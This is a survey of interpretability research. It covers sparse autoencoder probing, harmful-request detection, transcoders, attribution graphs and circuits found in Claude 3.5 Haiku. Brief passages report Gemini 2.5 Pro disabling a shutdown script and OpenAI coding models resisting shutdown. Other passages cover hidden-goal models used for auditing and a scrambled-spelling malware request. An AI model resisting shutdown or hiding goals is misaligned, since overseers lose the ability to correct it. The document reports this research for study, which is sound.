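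For detection, the team measured how often a method scored a text with the concept above a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For steering, a language model judged each response from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the concept appeared, whether the response followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The team combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Strong steering tends to put the concept everywhere and ruin the answer, and the harmonic mean gives such responses a low score.

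| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means (average activation with the concept minus average without) | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
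| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

Dictionary features did badly at both detecting concepts and steering, although the choice of concepts should have favoured them. Prompting beat them at steering in 94.5 per cent of comparisons. Part of the problem was the features' labels. Wu and colleagues admit that the automated method that produced them often describes particular words and misses more abstract concepts. When they ignored these labels and picked whichever feature best separated the labelled examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which only matched counting words, and steering did not improve.

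A feature that detects a concept well can still steer the model poorly, though, so the team may have picked the wrong features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose and labelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA on the same benchmark, so the dictionaries did contain useful directions for steering. But using supervision to find them removes much of the reason for having a dictionary, and LoRA itself did much worse than a plain prompt in the original test.

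### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested dictionary features on a task where they seemed likely to help. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so with little or messy data it may fit irrelevant patterns. A probe that uses only a few readable features should be less prone to this error.

The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet was happy. For each task, they found the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on the top 16 or 128. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the main tests on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

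Reporting only the best of many dictionaries would have overstated their performance, so the team simulated a practitioner choosing from a set of tools. For each task, the practitioner picks the tool that does best on one set of held-out data, then measures it on another. If dictionary probes are useful, adding them to the available tools should raise the final score.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose a dictionary probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, or by making one class rare. The practitioner chose dictionary probes for up to 40 tasks, but the average still did not improve. Dictionary probes also did not help when the team flipped up to half the training labels.

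For the last test, the team trained probes on eight tasks and then changed the kind of text, for example by switching language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Dictionary probes often generalised worse than an ordinary probe. One reason was that they could rely on features with little relevance to the task. A probe for the phrase "living room", for example, relied partly on a feature for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Removing features that another AI model ranked as less relevant improved the probe on two of the three tasks the team examined, so readable features made the probe's faults easier to fix.

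*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls these results "substantially more negative" than those the same researchers had posted a few months earlier. It also suggests that reconstruction error, which most work on dictionaries tried to reduce, may be a poor guide to usefulness.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind had more at stake, since its interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had released Gemma Scope. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team published the results of testing sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful user requests, including those with jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's safeguards).

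The training data paired harmful requests from one collection with harmless ones from another. The team disguised some harmful requests with role-play prompts and other jailbreaks. It also made harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking only how many words a dangerous text contains. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different collections. Its jailbreaks and its methods for making harmless requests look harmful did not appear in the training data.

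A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored above 0.999 on this unfamiliar data, where 1 is perfect. The best single dictionary feature could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted it and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the dictionaries further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

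The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored lower than probes trained on the real activations, by 0.002 on familiar data and 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The reconstructions were therefore missing some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent in new settings.

The linear probe scored almost perfectly, so the test could only show dictionary features matching it or falling short. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later said he would have been happy with a close second. The team also used features to clean its data, which helped the linear probe. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless collection contained questions. A linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcut. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found such flaws without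 a dictionary, by looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the features failed. The dictionaries may lack some of the concepts that make up harmful intent, which better autoencoders might fix. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not isolate something safety researchers want to detect.

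The team decided to do less basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It considered its own result too weak to justify the decision alone, and also cited failures elsewhere in steering, probing and unlearning. This evidence is not fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both probing studies. The team kept dictionaries as a tool for investigating puzzling failures and moved towards other work, such as comparing the internals of two versions of a model.

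### Random networks and repeated runs

Other tests examined whether the features reflect what the model has learned. Researchers often score a dictionary automatically, as Anthropic did in 2023, by how well a language model's descriptions of the features predict where they will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores do not indicate whether the underlying network has learned anything.

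This can happen because even a random network starts from a different list of numbers for each word, so an autoencoder can find features for single words, and those are easy to describe. Bricken and colleagues had already found such features in their model with shuffled weights. A person reading the features could tell a random network from a trained one, but the difference may not show in an average score.

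Smith and colleagues describe another way the average score can mislead. A dictionary of 100,000 features could have 99,000 that each respond to one particular pair of words and 1,000 that together reproduce the whole activation in an unreadable form. Almost every feature would score high, yet the dictionary would explain almost nothing. They recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

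Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random starting numbers. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. They saw the same problem in three models. The older type of autoencoder, which Anthropic used in 2023, was more stable between runs than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

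They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of the features a model uses. An auditor who finds no feature for some dangerous concept therefore learns little, because a second training run might have produced one. This weakens the hope, which Anthropic's researchers described in 2022, of making a model safe by going through all its features.

### When nobody knows what to look for

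Defenders of dictionary learning replied that these tests used the wrong task. A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of, while a dictionary needs no labels. Tom McGrath of the startup Goodfire argued that learning without labels is the only way to learn something new about a model. Kenny Peng and others made the same case in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

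Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying why models make things up when they came across features that seem to show whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent answers about unfamiliar subjects, or answer easy questions with "I don't know".

Marks, an Anthropic researcher who discussed the results publicly with Nanda, thought that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few concepts. He wanted tests in which people read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use. His own group had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. Removing the gender features made it rely on gender less, without any extra labelled data. Marks acknowledged that deleting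 gendered words from the text had since turned out to work well too.

Nanda replied to McGrath that discovery remained promising, but that his team had tested the more ambitious claims that dictionaries represent concepts crisply and break a model down completely. Marks argued that the probing experiments did not test those claims at all. But he treated dictionaries as only a rough tool for sorting activations, and granted that people who had hoped to go through every feature in a model probably had "a big update to make".

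### DeepMind's pragmatic vision

Nanda had already narrowed his hopes for the field by July 2025. That month he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin about tools that might pick up most of a model's concepts most of the time and serve as one safety method among several. On 1 December, the Google DeepMind team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which it gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal.

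Under the new approach, researchers first choose a "North Star", a goal that would help make very powerful AI safe. They then pick a "proxy task", which measures progress towards that goal on today's models. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, the proxy task might be to train a model to have a secret aim and test whether people who have not been told the aim can find it. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompts and reading the model's written reasoning, and build new methods only when those fail. They can still explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that confirms what they have found.

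The team used this approach to investigate why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found a conflict between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They did not go on to examine the model's internals. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so unclear priorities may not explain every case.

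The team gave several reasons for the change:

- Models now show behaviour worth studying directly, such as deception and evaluation awareness.
- Existing techniques struggle with long chains of reasoning and with models that act over many steps.
- Dictionaries still leave considerable errors, with no sign that these will disappear. Models can also compensate when researchers switch a part off, which muddies experiments.
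- Very powerful AI might arrive within two to five years, and the team wants its work to pay off in time.

It also regretted how it had spent 2024, when its researchers improved reconstruction error without knowing what level would be good enough, or for what purpose. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the decision, Nanda took his main example from Anthropic, whose researchers had suppressed evaluation awareness in a Claude model with simple steering after more complex methods had worked less well.

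### What critics think is lost

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. He worried that much of AI safety research no longer tries to solve the whole problem, though he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of that research. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps.

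*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a narrower objection. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that use only its outputs. If researchers judge both by the same test, the internal methods that survive will be those that score well on it, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Choosing methods this way could be a serious mistake if outputs and written reasoning become less informative in future models, because today's best method would then be a poor guide to which method people will need.

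Google DeepMind's researchers concede part of this. They disagree about how much undirected work to support, and they want some of the field to continue with ambitious reverse engineering, but they think curiosity-driven work already attracts too many researchers.

One of Google DeepMind's own examples favours its critics. Christina Lu and colleagues, working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, began with only a vague question about what the "assistant" character played by a chatbot is. After a month or two of exploration, they found that the direction of greatest variation in the activations seemed to represent this character. Only then could they set a measurable task, such as testing whether steering along that direction makes a model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the project might have made no progress if the researchers had started by looking for such a task.

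## How attribution graphs are made, 2024 to 2026

The outside tests measured how well dictionary features detected concepts and steered the model. Anthropic's team also wanted to use features to map circuits, which meant finding how active features affected one another. When Claude 3 Sonnet named the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, switching features off had shown that the California feature mattered, but not whether the Kobe Bryant feature, the Lakers feature or both had activated it.

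The MLP layers are the obstacle, as they were in 2021. Their neurons have cut-offs, so one feature's influence on another has no fixed value that can be read from the weights.

A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features replace the neurons, so once attention is frozen, one feature affects the next only through addition and multiplication. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky and others trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found that the features were at least as sparse, interpretable and faithful to the model as those of sparse autoencoders.

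### The same feature in every layer

Training one transcoder per layer still gives untidy circuits, because the residual stream carries a feature along after the model has computed it, and each layer's dictionary finds it again. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two features are present in five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third, which is present in the last three. Separate dictionaries would list 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features where three would be enough, and most of the arrows between them would only show a feature persisting from one layer to the next.

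Their answer was the crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several layers at once. Each feature has one activation but a separate direction in every layer. In an 18-layer research model, most features were strongest in one layer and weaker in the layers around it, and their directions drifted from layer to layer. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder did much better than 18 separate autoencoders, though at large budgets it needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. A 2026 paper, *fmxcoders*, casts doubt on how much of this structure really spans layers. It reports that only one or two layers effectively drive each feature of a standard crosscoder, even though the feature's directions spread evenly over all of them.

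In one variant, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A researcher can therefore trace a feature's effect in layer 10 directly to layer 1, where the feature first appeared, instead of following a chain of copies through the layers between. Lindsey and colleagues warned that the causal structure this shows probably differs from the one in the model.

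### Building the replacement model

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built a complete method on this variant in *Circuit Tracing*. They developed it on the 18-layer model and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

The first job is to train the cross-layer transcoder:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

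Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features. The predicted MLP output, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, adds up contributions from the features of every layer up to ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a total unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The training loss resembles a sparse autoencoder's, summed over all layers. The largest dictionaries had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku. Training takes a lot of compute. The team estimated that training a dictionary of 5 million features for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip.

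The researchers then replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and leave attention unchanged. They tested this replacement model on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded very easy ones. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. The mismatches arise partly because each layer receives the slightly wrong output of the layers before it, so errors accumulate.

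An explanation of a model that disagrees with the original half the time is of limited use. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt and keep three things from that run:

- the attention weights, which become fixed numbers
- the denominators of layer normalisation, also fixed
- the error at each layer and token, meaning the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's prediction, which they add back as a constant

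The local replacement model then reproduces every activation and output of the original exactly. The exact match is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would guarantee it even if the transcoder were useless.

### From activations to a graph

Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The attribution graph for this answer has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

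$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} \qquad\qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^T J_{s \to t}^{\,\ell}\; e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. $J$ describes what the frozen attention and normalisation do to the written direction on its way to the target's position and layer. The sum runs over every layer the source writes to before the target reads.

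The numbers below are made up, but the routes follow the team's graph. One feature makes the model more likely to output "DA", and its threshold is 1.

| From | To | Activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital" | say "DA" | 2 × 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "Analytics" | say "DA" | 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Error term | say "DA" | | 0.3 |
| say "DA" | next token "DAG" | 3 × 0.8 | 2.4 |
| "Group" | next token "DAG" | 2 × 0.5 | 1.0 |
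| "Digital" | next token "DAG" | 2 × 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Error term | next token "DAG" | | 0.4 |

The edges into the "DA" feature add up to 3.0, which is above the threshold and becomes its activation. The edges into "DAG" add up to 4.0.

A real prompt has roughly a hundred active features per token, and even a short one can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They rank nodes by their total influence on the answer, direct and indirect. They convert each node's incoming edges into shares, ignoring minus signs, then multiply the shares along each route and add the routes together. In the example, "DAG" gets 60 per cent of its input from the "DA" feature, which gets half of its own from "Analytics". "Analytics" has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, even though it has no direct edge to "DAG". "Digital" scores 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.29, "Group" 0.25, and the error terms 0.16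 together. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

That can still leave hundreds of nodes, so people group related features into what the team calls supernodes. For instance, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts, but for this prompt it only matters that the word begins with D. The team tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all its cases, and left readers to decide whether the groups made sense.

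### Testing a graph on the original model

Since the graph describes the local replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the original and compare the result with the graph's prediction. They usually flip their activations to negative values, because setting them to zero often has too little effect.

In the example, changing "Digital" from 2 to −2 lowers the total for the "DA" feature from 3.0 to 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off. The total for "DAG" falls from 4.0 to 1.2, losing 2.4 from that feature and 0.4 from the direct edge. In the actual experiment, suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the group of features for saying "DA".

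This result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers keep attention frozen during the test, so a drop in the next feature follows almost automatically from the arithmetic that produced the edge. The informative test is whether effects further along the chain also match the predictions. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect.

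The team also switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the effects on downstream features. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features influence which others. But when the team perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the two responded differently. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over more layers. Bigger dictionaries did not fix this and were slightly worse on some measures.

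Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how closely the replacement model's steps match the original model's. They thought their circuits might be accurate only "at a very coarse level". That may be enough to show that a model's answer depended on "Digital" and "Analytics", but it is weak support for claims about a long chain of intermediate steps.

### What the graphs leave out

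The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent with 88 active features per token. For Haiku the error was 21.7 per cent, even with 235. Small errors at each layer can add up to a large gap in a graph. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", 61 per cent of the influence on the answer traced back to the words of the prompt and the rest to error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37 per cent traced back to the words.

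In the worst cases, the errors hide everything of interest. The team gave Haiku a request for password-stealing malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team could not trace the cause of the refusal. This is a problem for safety work because people trying to get around a model's safeguards tend to write text unlike the text that transcoders are trained on.

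The graphs also show only active features, although a model sometimes gives an answer because something suppressed a feature that would otherwise have prevented that answer. Researchers can add a suppressed feature to the graph, but they have to guess which one. Feature splitting, where one concept is divided among several narrower features, is also a problem. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

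The team wrote that reading a graph takes "considerable time and effort". In their companion study of Haiku, they said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why a head attends where it does

Because the method freezes attention, its graphs also don't show why the model attends to one word rather than another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this only to the earlier "Sally". Anthropic's team had explained this kind of attention in small models in 2021 by describing induction heads, and Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their method could be seen as a regression here. Similarly, when Haiku picked option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph only traced the answer to the letter B.

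*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) addressed this problem by breaking a head's attention score into parts. If the residual stream at each token is a sum of features, the product of query and key that gives the score expands like (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd, where each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Researchers can then rank the pairs by the size of their contributions.

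For the "Sally" prompt, the heads that mattered attended partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the input to 3 to 10 per cent of the heads at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to words with a "correct answer" feature, and the researchers could change Haiku's answer by moving that feature to another option. They could not trace how Haiku recognised 1945 as correct, because that step fell within the error terms.

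The repair gives up one advantage of transcoders, since influence through MLP layers again depends on the prompt in complicated ways. To work out which head carried an edge, the team needs edges that cross only one layer, because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. It therefore went back to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. The method also explains a position's score but not why it was higher than the scores of other positions. In 2026, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, which offers another way to split queries and keys into readable parts, still described the field as lacking tools for this question.

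### Curves that features cut into pieces

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters are in the current line, although it receives only tokens of varying lengths. They found that it represents this count as a position on a curve in a few dimensions of its activations. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how much room is left.

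Sparse features divide the curve into segments, with each feature responding to its own range of counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, the brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. A graph made of such features is accurate but long, because it uses many features to represent one curve. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, by outside researchers, describes a search for the same structure in openly available models. The search found features with hill-shaped responses to position, but the automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

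In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) called failures of this sort a tax, because they make the truth harder to understand without making the explanation false. He was more worried about false explanations.

### Right outputs, wrong steps

A transcoder replaces a computation, and it may produce the same outputs by computing them differently. This is less of a worry with a sparse autoencoder, which describes what an activation contains, because even a clumsy description is still about that activation. Olah admits that when the field adopted transcoders in 2024, he underestimated how big a change it was to go from describing activations to replacing computations.

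His demonstration uses a network that computes absolute values, one for each number in its input. It does so with two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on this network found the right features. Olah then changed the training data so that one input, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], made up 5 per cent of it. The transcoder trained on this data learned a feature that fires on p and outputs p, as if the network had memorised it. The sparsity penalty favours this because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than the three that an accurate description needs.

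Suppose the memorising feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result to all three places. On [1, 1, 1] it gives [1, 1, 1], which is correct. If the input changes slightly to [0.9, 1, 1], the feature gives [0.9, 0.9, 0.9], while the real network gives [0.9, 1, 1].

Olah's proposed remedy was to penalise the transcoder during training when its output responded to small changes in the input differently from the real layer's. In the toy problem this removed the memorising feature, though it left some others slightly off. He does not expect the remedy to work unchanged on real models, since superposition would blur a real layer's responses and a perfect match might be undesirable. He asked readers to treat all of this with low confidence.

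The fault in the toy example depends on repeated training data, but researchers outside Anthropic later argued that cross-layer transcoders have a more general fault. By then, open tools had made the method easy to use. Anthropic had released its graph interface under a free licence. The library *circuit-tracer* computes graphs for any model that has trained transcoders, displays them in the same interface, and lets users set features to chosen values to test them. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a mechanism researchers already understood. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reproduced part of the crosscoder work on Google's Gemma 2.

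*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* made the general argument in February 2026 and appeared at that year's ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Anthropic's sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of all the directions a feature writes. Leaving aside the function that flattens large values, a feature that writes with length 1 to a single layer adds 1 to the penalty. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of four layers adds √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, whereas four separate features would add 4. Training therefore favours early features that write the results of later steps directly, even if the model computes those results one after another.

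The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to show this. It takes four inputs and checks whether the first two differ from each other and the last two also differ. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced its output perfectly without using any second-layer features, because it had learned a lookup table for the 16 possible input combinations. Its graph would show one step, even though the network takes two and breaks if the second layer's only neuron is removed.

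Anthropic had seen a milder case in its own graphs. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which a cross-layer transcoder merged into features in layer 1. The team liked the shorter graph but noted that it did not show how the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other across layers.

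For real language models the evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows the true circuits. In GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. The two kinds also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. The per-layer graph showed a little memorisation along with general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on a made-up licence. The researchers favour the second explanation but acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be correct in this case.

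## What attribution graphs showed inside Claude, 2025

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. Their cases range from a geography question to a version of the model with a planted goal. They tested most of the graphs by changing groups of features in the original model. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, which left less room to adjust the explanation afterwards. The method worked on roughly one prompt in four, and all the cases come from those prompts.

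### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku assigns a 98 per cent probability to "Austin" as the next word. It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the text alone does not show which it did.

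The team sorted the features in the graph into six groups:

- "Dallas", "state" and "capital" features respond to those words in the prompt. Some of the "capital" features also respond to the idea in other languages, including Turkish and Hindi.
- "Texas" features each represent something narrower, such as law and government in Texas. The team put them together because on this prompt only the state seems to matter.
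- "Say a capital" features make the names of capital cities more likely.
- "Say Austin" features make "Austin" more likely. One of them normally fires on landmarks in central Texas.

The "Dallas" group, with some help from "state", activates "Texas". Separately, "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both push towards "Austin", partly through the "say Austin" group and partly directly. The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "Austin". Both explanations have some support, but the graph alone does not show whether the Texas step matters to the answer.

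When the team suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups switched off, while "say a capital" barely changed. Haiku still named a state capital, but the wrong one, answering "Albany" or "Sacramento" with a probability of about a third each.

For a more demanding test, the team ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. It then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97 per cent, even though the prompt still said Dallas. The team repeated this with features from four other prompts:

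| City in the other prompt | Features swapped in for Texas | Strength | Haiku's new answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The swaps are good evidence that Haiku has a step for the state and that later steps use whatever it contains. A model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would not answer "Constantinople". Lindsey and colleagues treat such changes in the final answer as their most important check. Places that are not US states had to be swapped in at four times the strength, and the team suspects that they fit less naturally into the circuit. The swaps do not measure how much of the ordinary answer comes through the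 shortcut.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which covers five prompts, some about capitals, reports a similar split between early and late layers. When the researchers changed the place or other entity in a prompt, 64 per cent of the early-layer features carried over. Late-layer features were more specialised and mostly promoted particular output words.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that Haiku used an unstated diagnosis to answer a medical question. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The graph ran through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku suggested decreased appetite instead. That symptom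 is consistent with gallbladder disease, whose features had also been active. The team warned that one textbook case is no reason to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku plans rhymes before it starts a line of verse. The researchers had set out to show that it begins the line freely and looks for a rhyme only at the end. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had begun the second line.

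Suppressing Haiku's "rabbit" features before it wrote a line of a rhyming poem raised the probability of "habit" as the last word from 19 to 95 per cent. It also changed the words before the rhyme, from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit", so the planned word shapes the whole line. In a random sample of 25 poems, the team added features for "rabbit" or "green", and 70 per cent of the resulting lines ended in the added word. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems it examined. The feature dictionary may lack the features for the others, or Haiku may not always plan.

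### Why Haiku sometimes invents an answer

Haiku says Michael Jordan plays basketball. Asked about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, it apologises and says it can find no record of him. Something about the unfamiliar name helps trigger the apology, but that is only a small part of what the graphs show.

Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features, so Haiku declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. When Haiku recognises the name, "known answer" features suppress both groups, and Haiku answers. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando had already found similar features for familiar and unfamiliar subjects in another model, and the graphs add an account of how such features lead to an answer or an apology.

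The interventions mostly fitted this account. On the Batkin question, Haiku normally begins an apology with 99.7 per cent probability. Turning the "known answer" features up to 5× cut that to 9 per cent and made chess the most likely answer, at 51 per cent. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan question made Haiku answer with words such as "Hypothetical".

A hallucination can happen when the "known answer" features activate even though Haiku doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because Haiku recognised his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the team suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper. It also declined when asked about Josh Batson,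 an author of the interpretability study, until the team strengthened the features. At the highest setting, it credited him with "The Batson Principle". The features seem to track whether a name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether Haiku can list that person's papers.

The team acknowledges that the account is incomplete. The interventions needed to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Turning up the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question, even to 20×, left the probability of "basketball" at 99 per cent, although the graph suggests that it should have pushed Haiku towards an apology. It is also unknown how Haiku determines whether it can answer questions that do not involve a name. The Karpathy example is the only evidence linking the account to a hallucination that occurred without steering.

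### How a refusal forms

Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both. Mixing the two releases a toxic gas, so the refusal requires a small inference. In the graph, the words in the request activate features for the dangers of mixing the two chemicals, which activate features for harmful requests. Those activate features for refusing, and finally features for "I", the first word of Haiku's usual apology.

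The team suppressed one group at a time:

| Suppressed features | What Haiku wrote |
|---|---|
| None | A refusal |
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | A safety notice instead of an advertisement |
| User and assistant conversation | An immediate warning |

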